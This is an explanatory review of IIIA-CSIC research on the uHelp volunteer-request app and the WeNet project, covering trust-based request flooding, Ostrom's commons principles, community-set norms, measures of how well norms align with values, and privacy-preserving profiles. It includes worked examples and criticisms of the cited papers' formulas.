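# Community norms and diversity in online help: IIIA-CSIC's work on uHelp and the WeNet project

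## Community norms and the uHelp app, from 2012

The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) is part of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) and is based in Bellaterra, just outside Barcelona. Since about 2012, Nardine Osman, Carles Sierra and their colleagues there have worked on software for online communities with explicit rules that members can read and, eventually, change. They began with uHelp, a phone app for finding volunteers among the user's friends and friends of friends to help with everyday chores. In 2019 they brought this work to WeNet, "The Internet of Us", a much larger EU-funded research project.

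WeNet aimed to connect people who can support each other and to make use of their diversity, for instance in competence, culture or gender, according to the European Commission's project page, CORDIS's *New social media platform to enhance human interactions*. The University of Trento led a consortium of 15 partners from Europe, Israel, India, Mongolia, Paraguay, Mexico and China, according to DataScientia's *WENET* (2019). IIIA was responsible for the work on norms and interaction models, and CSIC's *WeNet* lists Osman as main researcher. DevelopmentAid's grants database entry, *WeNet* (2020), gives a contract value of 6,724,283 euros and a planned duration of 48 months, from January 2019 to the end of 2022. The project ran half a year longer, until June 2023, according to the pages of two partners, the Tübingen ethics centre IZEW (*WeNet*) and the Swiss research institute Idiap (*The Internet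 of US*).

### Norms, and two ways of making them stick

A norm is a rule that governs behaviour in a group. In many offices, for example, whoever takes the last of the coffee makes the next pot, though this norm is usually unwritten. In a normative system, explicit norms regulate the interactions of people or of software agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf. A lending library, for instance, has published rules on who may join, how many books a member may take and the fine for a late return.

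An electronic institution is a software environment that defines which roles exist, which steps an activity goes through, and what a person in each role may do at each step. An auction house has similar rules. Only registered buyers may bid, only the auctioneer may open a lot, and bids made after the hammer falls have no effect. In the 1990s, researchers at IIIA built an early electronic institution modelled on a Spanish fish market.

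Software can hold people to a norm by regimentation, which means building the norm in so that nobody can break it. For example, a cash machine with a daily limit will not pay out more. The alternative is enforcement, where people can break the norm but face a penalty afterwards, such as a fine for overstaying a two-hour parking limit. Regimentation takes little effort and is certain to work, but it makes no exception for emergencies and only covers acts that pass through the software, such as sending a message. It can't make a volunteer turn up at the school gate on time. uHelp therefore uses software to control who receives a request, and leaves the volunteer's conduct to ratings.

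### How a request spreads

The first conference paper on uHelp appeared in 2012. The fullest account of the app, *uHelp* (Osman, Rosell and colleagues, 2023), starts with the example of a parent who is stuck at work and needs someone to collect a child from school in half an hour. A message to an existing WhatsApp group would reach people the parent does not want for that job. Choosing recipients by hand takes time the parent does not have, so uHelp automates the choice.

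The user first picks a type of task. There are six specific types, including caring for a relative, lending an item and standing in for someone at work, plus a general "Help me" with a free description. The user then makes the request either public, so everyone with the app receives it, or private, so it travels only through the user's own social network. For a private request, the user also sets a minimum level of trust and a maximum number of hops. Friends are one hop away, and friends of friends are two. A mother might ask only her most trusted friends to do the school run, while an elderly man who wants his medicine delivered could relax both settings.

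Pressing the help button starts a flooding algorithm, which passes a message from neighbour to neighbour through a network. The app treats every contact who has installed it as a friend. Each user has a trust value between 0 and 1 for each friend, and this value can differ from task to task.

1. The request leaves the requester with a "path trust" of 1 and a list of the people it has passed through, which at this point holds only the requester.
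2. For each friend, the software combines the path trust so far with the sender's trust in that friend for this task. If the result reaches the threshold and the hop limit allows another step, the friend receives the request.
3. On arrival, the software checks that the friend is not already on the list, so that requests cannot go round in circles, and that the time for answering has not run out. A pop-up asks the friend to volunteer. Meanwhile the request moves on to the friend's own friends under the same test, without waiting for an answer.
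4. If the same request reaches someone again by another route, that person sees no second pop-up. The software sends the request onward again only if the path trust has risen by more than a set margin, σ.

The rule for combining trust values in step 2 has to be one under which trust never increases along a path. Osman and colleagues use the minimum and mention the product as an alternative:

- **Minimum:** new path trust = min(path trust so far, sender's trust in the next person)
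- **Product:** new path trust = path trust so far × sender's trust in the next person

Taking the minimum gives a chain the lowest trust value among its links, regardless of its length. Multiplying the values lowers trust at every step, so three links of 0.9 give 0.729.

The difference matters for step 4. Suppose A sets a threshold of 0.7 and allows three hops. A trusts B at 0.8 and C at 1.0, B and C each trust D at 0.9, and D trusts E at 0.9. The request reaches D first through B and later through C.

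| Route | Minimum at D | Minimum at E | Product at D | Product at E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through B (0.8, 0.9), then E (0.9) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.648 |
| Through C (1.0, 0.9), then E (0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Under the product, the first route takes the request only as far as D, because 0.648 is below 0.7. The request can reach E only by the second, better route, so D's node has to forward it again when it arrives that way. Under the minimum, the request already reaches E through B.

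Osman and colleagues correctly conclude that, as far as trust is concerned, re-sending is unnecessary under the minimum, but the reason they give is wrong. They write that a new path can only lower trust, yet in the example trust at D rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A better reason is that under the minimum a request gets through exactly when every link on the way meets the threshold. Once D has received it, only D's own trust in E determines whether E receives it too, so a stronger path to D makes no difference. However, the re-sending test checks only trust, so if a request reaches someone by a long route first and a short one later, the software may not use the extra hops that the short route leaves.

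The margin σ limits traffic. If σ is zero, the number of messages can grow exponentially with the number of people in some networks, because every loop-free path may carry its own copy. But setting σ too high makes the software ignore better paths that would have reached new people. The developers recommend finding a value by experiment.

The flooding algorithm also rests on a bigger assumption, that trust carries over from one person to the next. A's trust in B describes how well B would collect the child, but the algorithm also uses it to measure how far A can rely on B's opinion of D. These are different, because a dependable person can still be a poor judge of others. Osman and colleagues separate trust in someone's judgement from trust in their performance when they discuss sharing ratings between users, but the flooding algorithm does not.

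Several people may volunteer, and the requester picks one, perhaps after a chat or a phone call. The app then uses the same flooding algorithm to notify the others that they are no longer needed. If the chosen volunteer drops out after that, the app cancels the request, because contacting the others again would be complicated. The requester would have to start again, even with only half an hour to spare.

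### From ratings to trust

Every friend starts at a middling trust level, "fair", which the user can change by hand. After that, trust depends mostly on ratings. When a volunteer has finished, the requester gives a mark from 1 (complete failure) to 7 (complete satisfaction). The system stores the mark with the names of both people, the activity (such as feeding) and its "object" (such as a toddler).

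The idea is to predict how someone will do a new task from how they did similar ones. The full model makes two estimates and mixes them, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

trust for the task = α × trust regarding the object + (1 − α) × trust regarding the activity

For the object, the model takes an average of past ratings, weighted by similarity:

trust regarding the object = sum of (similarity × rating) ÷ sum of similarities

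Suppose a father needs someone to look after his toddler. He once rated a neighbour 7 for looking after a preschooler, which has a similarity of 0.9 to the present case, and 3 for looking after a teenager, which has a similarity of 0.3. The weighted average is (0.9 × 7 + 0.3 × 3) ÷ 1.2 = 6, whereas a plain average would be 5. The model also ignores experiences whose similarity is below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.4, it would ignore the rating for the teenager, and the neighbour's score would be 7.

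The similarities come from a tree of categories in which a toddler is a kind of child, and so on. The formula, which Li and colleagues published in 2003, multiplies three factors:

similarity = e^(−a·l) × tanh(b·h) × tanh(c·d)

Here l is the distance between the two categories in the tree, h is the depth of the narrowest category that contains both, and d measures how informative that shared category is (rarer categories are more informative). The constants a, b and c set the influence of each factor, and developers can tune them to how a community uses the words.

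Activities need different handling from terms like "toddler" and "child" because they form a hierarchy of parts, in which feeding, for example, is part of babysitting. OpinioNet, an earlier IIIA algorithm, passes ratings up and down this hierarchy. Good ratings for preparing meals raise a volunteer's estimated rating for babysitting as a whole, and if a volunteer has no ratings for changing nappies, the algorithm estimates one from the rating for babysitting.

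The weighted average can rely too heavily on one past rating. Because the formula divides by the total similarity, a lone rating that clears the cut-off becomes the whole estimate, however faint the resemblance. One 7 for a loosely related favour gives the same estimate as a dozen 7s for the same job. The account also leaves out how a result on the scale from 1 to 7 becomes the value between 0 and 1 that the flooding algorithm needs. The conversion is probably a simple rescaling, but the choice affects who clears a given threshold.

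Most users will have rated only a few people, so Osman and colleagues propose letting friends share ratings, giving more weight to raters whose past marks resemble the user's own. This remained a proposal, and the app they released was also much simpler than the model in other ways. It treated two tasks as either similar (1) or not (0), which reduces the weighted average to a plain average over the similar tasks. Its trust model used only the tree of categories and left out the hierarchy of activities. In the design, each person's node passes messages to the next, but the released system ran on a central server.

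### The trial in Barcelona

IIIA designed the app with the Catalan federation of single-parent families. The researchers first met 18 volunteers from the single-parent community in Barcelona, who liked the idea because it would take less work than assembling a WhatsApp group by hand and offer more privacy than writing to an existing one. The volunteers influenced the design considerably, asking for the general "Help me" request, two of the specific tasks (having something delivered and finding a substitute), and trust and friendship levels for each task.

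The parents had more trouble when the researchers came back with a working app. They installed it and tried it out in front of the researchers, but had to be reminded how requests spread. Osman and colleagues write that the app "was not intuitive enough". This is a problem because the app's only safeguard is a pair of settings. A mother who does not understand what "friends of friends" does with her request cannot really decide who learns that her child is waiting at school.

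The parents then used uHelp for a month in 2016. The researchers had built a dashboard to track the number of users, friends per user, requests made, tasks completed and requests that expired, but they published none of those figures. They reported instead that the interface needed work and that the community remained "interested and excited". Readers therefore cannot tell how often a request found a volunteer, or whether people reached through a chain of friends ever agreed to help. The trial also did not compare uHelp with the WhatsApp groups it was meant to improve on.

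*Understanding Help as a Commons* (2020), by Marta Poblet (RMIT University, Australia) and Sierra, describes a two-month pilot with single parents in Catalonia, in which a community of about 70 families grew to 267 members as parents brought in close contacts. At the time of writing, another 27 local communities of relatives, co-workers and members of professional organisations were active, and the app was available in seven languages. These figures show that people were willing to join, but they don't measure how much help members gave each other.

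The 2020 paper also describes a later stage of the app than the 2023 paper does. Separate communities, each with its own members, were still planned in the 2023 paper but are a working feature in the 2020 one. This later version limits the trust model further, because requesters can rate only volunteers who are in their contact list. They therefore cannot rate helpers the app finds two or three hops away, although reaching such people is what distinguishes it from an ordinary group message.

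### Help as a commons

Poblet and Sierra wanted to know whether communities of this kind could last, so they turned to the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Garrett Hardin had famously argued that users of a shared pasture will ruin it, because each gains by grazing one more animal while all share the harm. Ostrom found many communities that had avoided this "tragedy of the commons" for generations, and in 1990 she set out eight design principles based on the ones that worked.

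Help may be only partly a resource of that sort. Ostrom classified goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and by whether one person's use leaves less for the rest. While Bob collects Alice's child he cannot help anyone else, so Alice has used up some of the available help. But every new member also brings hours of their own, whereas a pasture does not grow when another herder arrives. Poblet and Sierra accept that this holds only as long as requests and offers stay in balance, and that a community that grows without control could break up.

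They then check the app against the principles one at a time.

| Ostrom's principle | What uHelp had in 2020 | Verdict of Poblet and Sierra |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Requests stay within one community and its members | Very well met |
| 2. Rules on taking and contributing that match each other and local conditions | Well-rated volunteers receive the more sensitive requests; nobody has to volunteer | Very well met |
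| 3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them | Nothing yet | Room for improvement |
| 4. Monitors who are users themselves or answer to them | Automatic checks by the software | Very well met |
| 5. Graduated sanctions for breaking rules | Trust drops with each bad rating, and fewer requests arrive | Reasonably well met |
| 6. Quick and cheap ways to settle conflicts | Nothing yet | Room for improvement |
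| 7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Anyone can start a community and make it hidden, private or public | Very well met |
| 8. Several layers of organisation in larger systems | No messages between communities | Not relevant yet |

Sierra helped build the app he is assessing, and some of the marks look generous. Ostrom's fourth principle requires the people who monitor a resource to be accountable to those who use it. Poblet and Sierra point out that automatic monitoring requires few resources, but in 2020 the members had no say in what the software checked because the third principle was still unmet.

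The sanctions are weaker than they appear in the table. Only volunteers are rated, so someone who asks for help every week and never offers any loses nothing. A careless volunteer does lose trust, but as a result they get fewer requests for favours, which they may not mind. Poblet and Sierra mention initial results in which members who had lost trust increasingly found their own requests unmet. They give no data for this, and it is hard to see how it would happen, since trust values are private and the requester's trust value doesn't affect where the app sends a request.

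The paper's own remedy for free riders is a norm. In its example, a member who has received help more than five times in three months without volunteering once may make only one request a month. uHelp could easily block requests that break such a norm, because every request passes through the app, which would only have to keep count. At the time, this was an example of what communities would later be able to write for themselves. The paper lists tools for writing, checking and voting on norms among the next steps, and the acknowledgements name WeNet among the app's funders.

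CSIC's *uHelp*, an undated one-page technology offer, also describes the app. CSIC had registered the software with a notary and was looking for partners to license it or develop it further. The sheet lists chronic patients, single-parent families and elderly people as possible users. It attributes the app's efficiency to the flooding algorithm and doesn't give the number of users.

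## Letting members set the rules and checking rules against values

In 2020, members of a uHelp community could not yet write their own rule against free riders or vote on one. Osman and Sierra had already described what this would take in *A Roadmap for Self-Evolving Communities* (2014), a position paper for a conference on social intelligence in Barcelona. They objected that engineers decide how people interact online, including how much privacy each person gets, while users have no say. They wanted members to discuss and change their own norms, and software that would adapt each time they did.

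### Four stages from discussion to software

In the first stage, members propose norms, argue about them and agree on a set. Software could help by suggesting norms that might work better, based on the community's past or a similar community's, and by providing tools for debate and voting. One idea was to weight votes by how trustworthy or involved each member is. That would favour established members. Someone who only asks for help on uHelp never earns a rating, so the people who need the app most could have the least say in how it works.

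In the second stage, software translates the agreed norms from everyday language into a formal one. Formal languages for norms usually describe what is permitted, forbidden or obligatory. Osman and Sierra wanted a language that could express what members need, that translation software could produce, and that the community's software could execute. In 2014 the translation was the hard part. Researchers had put far less work into translating English into logic than into Spanish. Some avoided the problem by having people write in a controlled language, a restricted form of English with no ambiguous sentences.

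The third stage changes the community's software so that it applies the norms. On a trading site, for example, the members might agree that a buyer may rate a seller only once. The software can regiment this norm by blocking a second rating. But if they agree that only people with sufficient credit may bid, the software cannot block the others because it has no access to credit information, which is private.

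For norms of the second kind, Osman and Sierra rely on sanctions. The software would check whether members had complied and reward or punish them accordingly. This doesn't fully solve their own example, because the software cannot check a bidder's credit before or after the bid. It can only detect that a winning bidder has failed to pay, so the site would be punishing non-payment, and someone who bid without the money but lost the auction would go unpunished.

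In the fourth stage, the software runs and enforces the norms. Timing changes is difficult because a community rarely pauses for software updates. If members change the bidding rules during an auction, some bidders have already acted under the old ones. Osman and Sierra suggested borrowing from methods that let different versions of an application work together. When members want another change, the cycle starts again.

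The paper was a research agenda, and the researchers had not built such a system. Five years later, Osman still listed "closing the cycle" as a research challenge.

### Control within limits

That list comes from Osman's (2019) *Value-Driven Adaptive Norms*, a talk about WeNet at Future Tech Week in Barcelona. She kept the four stages and added values. She argued that people base their norms on practical requirements and on what they care about, so norms should change when either changes. She also wanted software to learn when a norm needs changing, and to formally verify that a set of norms has the properties its authors intended.

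The talk also raised doubts about giving members control. Members might never agree, a dictator might take over, or a majority might ignore a minority's rights. Osman defined a wrong decision as one that is illegal or unethical, and answered that people should have control as long as they break no legal or ethical requirement.

This answer works best for protecting minorities. If a majority votes to hide requests from members of one religion, a ban on discrimination written into the software could block the norm. It helps less against dictatorship, because members may legally vote to let the founder decide everything, and whether that is unethical depends on who wrote the ethical code. It doesn't help a community that can't agree, since failing to decide is neither illegal nor unethical.

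Osman's own doubts weaken the answer further. She thought developers could encode legal requirements much as they encode a community's own norms, but she called ethical requirements "more tricky" and asked whether all of them can be formally specified, giving fairness and gender equality as examples. If some cannot, software cannot check a new norm against them, and people, such as a moderator or an appeals panel, would have to provide the protection. That is reasonable, but it gives somebody other than the members the last word. Osman also suggested separating absolute moral principles from values, which could help because a short list of absolute prohibitions is easier to encode than a full account of fairness.

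### Scoring a norm against a value

To check norms against values, software needs a measure of how well the norms fit the values. Sierra, Osman and colleagues presented one at a workshop in 2019 and then in *Value alignment* (2021). They describe the world as states, actions, and transitions in which an action leads from one state to another. A value is a preference between states. For a given person and value, each pair of states gets a number from −1 to 1, positive if the second state is better, negative if it is worse and 0 if they are equally good. For example, someone who values equality between men and women would give a positive number to a move from unequal to equal pay.

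Norms matter here because they change the state an action leads to. Suppose someone with 500 euros receives a salary of 2,000 euros. Without taxes, they end up with 2,500 euros. With a 20% income tax, they end up with 2,100. Sierra and colleagues call the world with the norm applied a "normative world".

A path is a sequence of transitions in which each starts where the last one ended. The alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference over all transitions on all paths in the normative world:

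alignment = sum of the preferences for every transition on every path ÷ total number of transitions

For example, a world might have two paths of two transitions each, with preferences of 0.5 and 0.2 on one path and −0.1 and 0.4 on the other. The preferences add up to 1.0, and dividing by the four transitions gives an alignment of 0.25.

This number alone doesn't show that the norm did any good, because the world might have scored 0.3 without it. Sierra and colleagues therefore also define relative alignment, which is one norm's score minus another's. In this example, the norm's alignment relative to having no norm would be −0.05.

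Most worlds have too many paths to list. Ten rounds of a game with four possible outcomes per round give 4¹⁰ paths, or just over a million. The solution is Monte Carlo sampling, which picks paths at random, cuts them to a fixed length and averages over them.

### Taxes in the prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues tried the measure on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players, α and β, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always gains more by defecting, but both gain more if both cooperate than if both defect. They play ten times and add up their gains. The three norms are no tax, an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and a fixed tax of one third. The table gives the gains of α and β, in that order, after tax.

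| | No tax | Incremental tax | Fixed tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| α defects, β cooperates | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| α cooperates, β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

The value they tested was equality, which α could understand in four ways. On the strictest reading, α simply wants a smaller gap between the players, measured as a share of the richer player's total. If x and y are the two totals before a game and x′ and y′ the totals after it, then:

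preference = |x − y| ÷ max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| ÷ max(x′, y′)

Two other definitions mix equality with α's own gain, and the last counts only that gain. Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 paths for each combination of definition and playing style. In most combinations, one player always made the same move while the other chose at random.

- With the strict definition, the incremental tax came first whenever one player had a fixed move, and the other two norms tied.
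- With the mixed definitions, all three norms tied, except that the incremental tax came first when β always defected and so earned more than α.
- With the selfish definition, having no tax came first or shared first place.
- When both players chose at random, all three norms tied under every definition.

The strict results make sense because a fixed tax takes the same share from both players, leaving the proportional gap between them unchanged, while the incremental tax takes a larger share from whoever earns most. But if the players start out equal, no norm can score above zero on this definition. The gap after one game is the gap before the next, so all the gaps along a path cancel except the first and last. The incremental tax scores highest only because it leads to less inequality than the others.

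The tie under random play is harder to accept. Sierra and colleagues explain that random choices lead to an egalitarian society, so no norm is preferable to another. However, random play evens out gains only on average, and in a typical run of ten games one player pulls ahead. If both start with nothing, the final gap averages about 28% of the richer player's total without tax and about 23% with the incremental tax, so the tax should still rank slightly higher under the strict definition. Sierra and colleagues published the rankings but not the scores or the margin below which they counted a difference as a tie.

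One of the mixed definitions also doesn't match their description, which is that a higher personal gain is preferred only if equality is not lower. The formula takes half of α's proportional gain and subtracts half of β's. If both have 10 and then α defects while β cooperates, α has 19 and β still has 10. The formula gives this move a positive score of 9 ÷ 38, or about 0.24, even though it made the players less equal.

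The players in this test also never react to the tax. Under the incremental tax, each player gets 3 whether both cooperate or both defect, so the tax removes the whole reward for cooperation, which real players would probably notice. Since people adopt norms largely to change behaviour, a score that assumes random behaviour leaves out much of what a community would want to know.

### What the measure needs from people

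Someone also has to supply the preferences, which is most of the work for a real community. Sierra and colleagues say that these should depend on relevant properties of each state, such as whether men and women earn the same, but leave the general method for calculating them to future work.

The measure also gives every path and every transition equal weight, so a disaster that almost never happens counts as much as a common event. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting paths by their probability where it is known. They also mention giving more weight to the distant future, or favoring steady improvement over ups and downs.

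A group's verdict can also depend on the order in which it combines the scores. Suppose Ana and Ben are judging a change that affects security and privacy. Ana scores it 0.8 for security and −0.4 for privacy, while Ben scores it −0.4 for security and 0.8 for privacy. The community averages across people but takes the lowest score across values, because it doesn't want a gain on one value to offset a loss on another.

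| Order | First step | Group's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Values first, then people | Ana −0.4, Ben −0.4 | −0.4, against |
| People first, then values | Security 0.2, privacy 0.2 | 0.2, in favour |

Plain averaging at both steps avoids the problem and gives 0.2 either way. But it lets a large gain for some members outweigh a serious loss for others, which is the issue Osman raised in the question about minorities.

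### Searching for better norms

A computer can search for good norms once it has a way to score them. Nieves Montes, then a doctoral student at IIIA, and Sierra first did this in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021), using the alignment measure on a toy system. A parametric norm has fixed wording but adjustable numbers, like a tax with a variable rate. The rule against free riders proposed for uHelp has the same form. A community could vary how many times a member may receive help before having to volunteer, and keep the number that scores best.

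In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) presented a general version of the method and two tools for examining the result. The first is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, which their 2021 paper had already applied to norms. Suppose norm A alone raises alignment by 0.1, norm B alone by 0.2, and both together by 0.5. A adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. B's is 0.3. A community could use this to find and drop norms that contribute little. The second tool examines how compatible several values are under the same norms.

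In another IIIA thesis, *Value-aligned norm selection* (2021), Serramia Amoros developed methods for a decision maker to choose the norms that best fit a society's moral values. Serramia and colleagues wrote in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023) that researchers often use functions that rate how far a norm promotes a value, but usually don't define them mathematically. They named the work of Sierra and colleagues as an exception.

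These methods could suggest norms in the first stage of the roadmap. They can't replace the members' discussion, because the norm they compute as best is only as good as the preferences used to compute it.

### Spelling out what fairness means

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) addresses where those preferences come from. It represents a value as a taxonomy, with an abstract idea at the top, more specific meanings below it, and properties that software can check at the bottom. Each item has an importance score, which can differ between communities.

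Their example comes from uHelp. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant balanced give and take, so that nobody would keep asking for help without offering any. A community of volunteers supporting older people needed a different definition, because the older people mostly need help and aren't expected to return it. For this community, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. In the model, it gives give and take an importance of 0 and an even workload an importance of 0.9.

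To score a community, Osman and d'Inverno multiply how far it satisfies each property by the property's importance, add up the results and divide by the number of properties. In their example, give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while an even workload has 0.5 and 0.9:

alignment = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475

They call this a weighted average, but a true weighted average would divide by the total importance, 1.5, and give 0.63. Under their formula, a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75, so scores from communities with different weights are hard to compare.

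The property for give and take has a more serious mistake. As described in words, members should not ask for more help than they offer, but the formula requires requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, which is the opposite. The satisfaction score has the same error, so a member who asks ten times for every offer scores better than one who asks and offers equally. Turning the fraction upside down would easily fix this. But Osman and d'Inverno expect members to agree on the abstract ideas and engineers to write the properties, and members who don't read formulas would have trouble spotting the mistake. Trying the rule on a few invented members before adopting it would help them catch it.

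The model makes disagreements about a value easier to see, but it doesn't settle them. Osman and d'Inverno leave open how a group should agree on its taxonomy, but mention voting, negotiation and automatic aggregation as options. People can supply the importance numbers, which takes effort, or software can learn them, which introduces errors. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the second approach, inferring what agents value from their preferences and behaviour.

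Values and membership also change over time. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) say that detecting when a community's norms no longer match its members' values is still an open challenge. They propose both refining the norms and influencing the members' values. The roadmap covered only adapting norms to people, and a community might reasonably object to software that tries to change its members' values.

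### From members' words to executable rules

Language models have made the roadmap's second stage much more practical than it was in 2014. Osman (2025) lists a current doctoral project at IIIA in which Shuxian Pan uses these models to formalise norms from text, but no results appear to be public yet.

*LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (2026), by other researchers, describes how to turn plain-language descriptions into rules in the Run-Time Event Calculus, a formal language for working out what is permitted, prohibited or obligatory as events happen. The language model only translates, and a conventional program applies the rules, because having a model reason about every event would be slow and expensive. This division would suit an online community, which changes its norms occasionally but has to apply them to every message.

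The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that language models make formal languages more accessible to non-experts but leave a "semantic gap" between what people meant and what the formula requires. Experts can also create such a gap without using a language model, as two did with the upside-down fraction in the fairness example.

Another option is to skip the formal language and have a language model judge behaviour directly against a norm written in plain words. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tests how well models do this with stories told in text and images. This approach could cover norms such as "be considerate to newcomers", which are hard to write as a formula. But members would know only the wording of their norm, and would have to trust the model to interpret it the same way each time.

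## How WeNet combined personal and community rules, 2019 to 2021

The norms in the 2014 roadmap belonged to whole communities. In WeNet, the researchers added norms that belong to one person. *Open Social Systems* (Osman, Sierra and colleagues, 2020) described the first version of this design. In one example, a community requires donations of at least 5 euros, and one member never wants to give more than 50. Any donation between the two amounts satisfies both norms, but the member may not want others to know the upper limit, so the software has to apply a personal norm without revealing it.

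They also wanted norms to cover whom people deal with, because earlier normative systems had mostly regulated what people do. Someone might want to ask only female friends for support during a break-up, or never ask an ex-husband for help. In *Empowering Users in Online Open Communities* (2021), Osman, Chenu-Abente and colleagues extended the design and worked through a longer example.

### Profiles made of data and norms

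In the 2021 version, people and communities each have a profile, P = (D, N), where D is data and N is a set of norms. A person's data describe where they are, what they are doing, who is with them and which objects they have. In the example, a character named Ethan is napping in his bedroom and owns a red Toyota. A community's data include its members, its suspended accounts and the number of requests each member has made in a row without offering help.

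A norm has the form "IF condition THEN consequence". Both parts consist of simple statements, which authors can join with "and" or negate with "not". Ethan's profile contains this individual norm:

IF it is nap time and there is a notification, THEN suppress the notification.

Community norms have the same form but apply to everything members do in the community. They can set out procedures, define unethical behaviour or encourage people to contribute.

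The 2020 version still used the terms "obligatory" and "forbidden" inside its if-then statements. The 2021 version mostly states what the software does, which amounts to regimentation. For conduct outside the software, a norm's condition can describe a violation and its consequence can impose a penalty. In the example community, if a volunteer promises to help and then doesn't, the software suspends the volunteer's account for 24 hours. However, the norm mistakenly sends the message "Your account is suspended" to the person who asked for help instead of the volunteer.

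### Controlling what others can see

Two further sets of rules give owners control over their profiles. Building rules determine where the information in a profile may come from. For example, a person may switch off all sensors or let the phone record its location. A community may let any member enter information, or only its president.

Visibility rules determine who can see which part of a profile, and when. Everything starts out private, so only the owner and the owner's decision engine have access. The visibility rules then produce shared profiles, which have three parts:

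XP = (P′, S, C)

P′ is the information to share, S is the set of people or organisations that receive it, and C is the condition for sharing it. For example, someone might let friends see their exact location, but only while asking them to meet up.

P′ doesn't have to be an exact extract from the private profile, because owners can make information less precise in three ways:

- **Granularity** replaces a part with the whole that contains it, such as Barcelona with Catalonia.
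- **Generality** replaces a concept with a broader one, such as "father" with "relative".
- **Partiality** leaves something out, such as the brand of a car.

Alice's private profile contains the address "Calle Enric Granados 15, 08008 Barcelona", but her shared profile contains only "Barcelona". Other people's software can check whether she is in the same city without having her street address. Profile owners have to choose carefully how much detail to share. Ethan's shared profile, for example, leaves out his house number but still gives his street and postcode.

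These rules protect people from other members more than from whoever runs the system. Osman and colleagues leave open whether a decision engine runs on the user's phone or on a remote server. On a server, the private profile has to leave the phone, and users have to trust the operator. That trust matters because of the amount of data involved. Helm (2024), who was responsible for WeNet's ethics work, writes in *How platform power undermines diversity-oriented innovation* that matching people by diversity required comprehensive profiles, so most of the project's work revolved around collecting data.

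### How the decision engine works

Each user has a decision engine, and people interact only through these engines. An engine works in five steps:

1. It receives a message or registers an event. Messages come from its own user, for example when they press a button, or from another user's engine. Events include alarms and deadlines.
2. It collects the relevant norms. For a message, these are the norms of the community in which someone sent it, the user's individual norms and any norms attached to the message. For an event, they are the user's norms and those of the community concerned, if there is one.
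3. It goes through the norms one by one and lists their consequences, such as notifying the user, forwarding the message or setting a timer.
4. It checks whether these consequences have consequences of their own, and repeats this until it finds no new ones.
5. It carries out the consequences on the list.

Ethan's nap shows why the fourth step is necessary. When a request arrives, the first consequence is to notify him. His nap norm applies only when the engine checks that consequence. If the engine acted straight after step 3, his phone would wake him before that check.

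The sender's engine checks a request against the norms before sending it on. The receiver's engine then checks it against the community norms again, in case the sender has tampered with their own software. If the request breaks a norm, the engine discards it or applies whatever penalty the community has set.

However, the second check works only if the receiver's engine has the information it needs. In the example community, members who have made five requests in a row without offering help cannot make another. But in the profiles that Osman and colleagues list, the community shares each member's count only with that member. If Bob, who has already made five requests, altered his software to send a sixth, Alice's engine would have no count to check it against.

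Suspended accounts raise the same problem, because only the account holder knows about the suspension. Osman and colleagues assume that members' devices jointly store the community profile on a distributed ledger, a shared record without a central administrator. The ledger would help only if the devices could check information that their owners cannot see, and Osman and colleagues do not describe such a check.

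### Finding a padel partner

In the 2021 example, Alice is a novice who wants to play padel, a racket sport, that evening. One of her norms limits her requests to people in her city. For this request, she adds a norm that the other player must have a car to drop her off afterwards. She has made three requests in a row, which the community's limit allows.

Alice has to share both norms, because a private norm has no effect on other people's devices. In an example from the 2020 paper by Osman and colleagues, a user privately restricts her requests to people in Barcelona, but a man in Rome still sees one because his device hasn't received the restriction.

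As in uHelp, the request spreads from friends to friends of friends. Alice's friends are Bob, Carla and Dave. Bob's engine forwards the request to Fiona and George, Carla's to Ethan, and Dave's to Fiona.

| Person | Shared location | Shares having a car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Barcelona | Yes | Notified |
| Carla | Barcelona | No, her profile doesn't mention a car | Not notified |
| Dave | None | No, though he has one | Not notified |
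| Fiona | Barcelona | Yes | Not notified |
| George | London | Yes | Not notified |
| Ethan | Barcelona | Yes | Notified after his nap |

Bob meets both of Alice's conditions. Carla doesn't, because her engine has no information about a car and so treats her as not having one. George is in the wrong city. Fiona meets both conditions but has a private norm that blocks padel requests sent by anyone who isn't a professional. Fiona is a professional in the text but intermediate in her profile in the listing, so her norm would also exclude players at her own level.

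Ethan, a professional without such a norm, sees the request when he wakes up and accepts. But his nap norm only suppresses notifications, so the system would need another norm to deliver them later. Osman and colleagues mention this possibility elsewhere in the paper, in an example where an alarm clock triggers the delivery of messages that arrived during the night.

The listing and the walk-through also differ on Alice's city norm. In the listing, the norm forwards her request only to friends in her city. In the walk-through, the request also reaches George's engine in London, which doesn't notify him. The second version is more useful, because a friend in London may know padel players in Barcelona.

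### What privacy costs Dave

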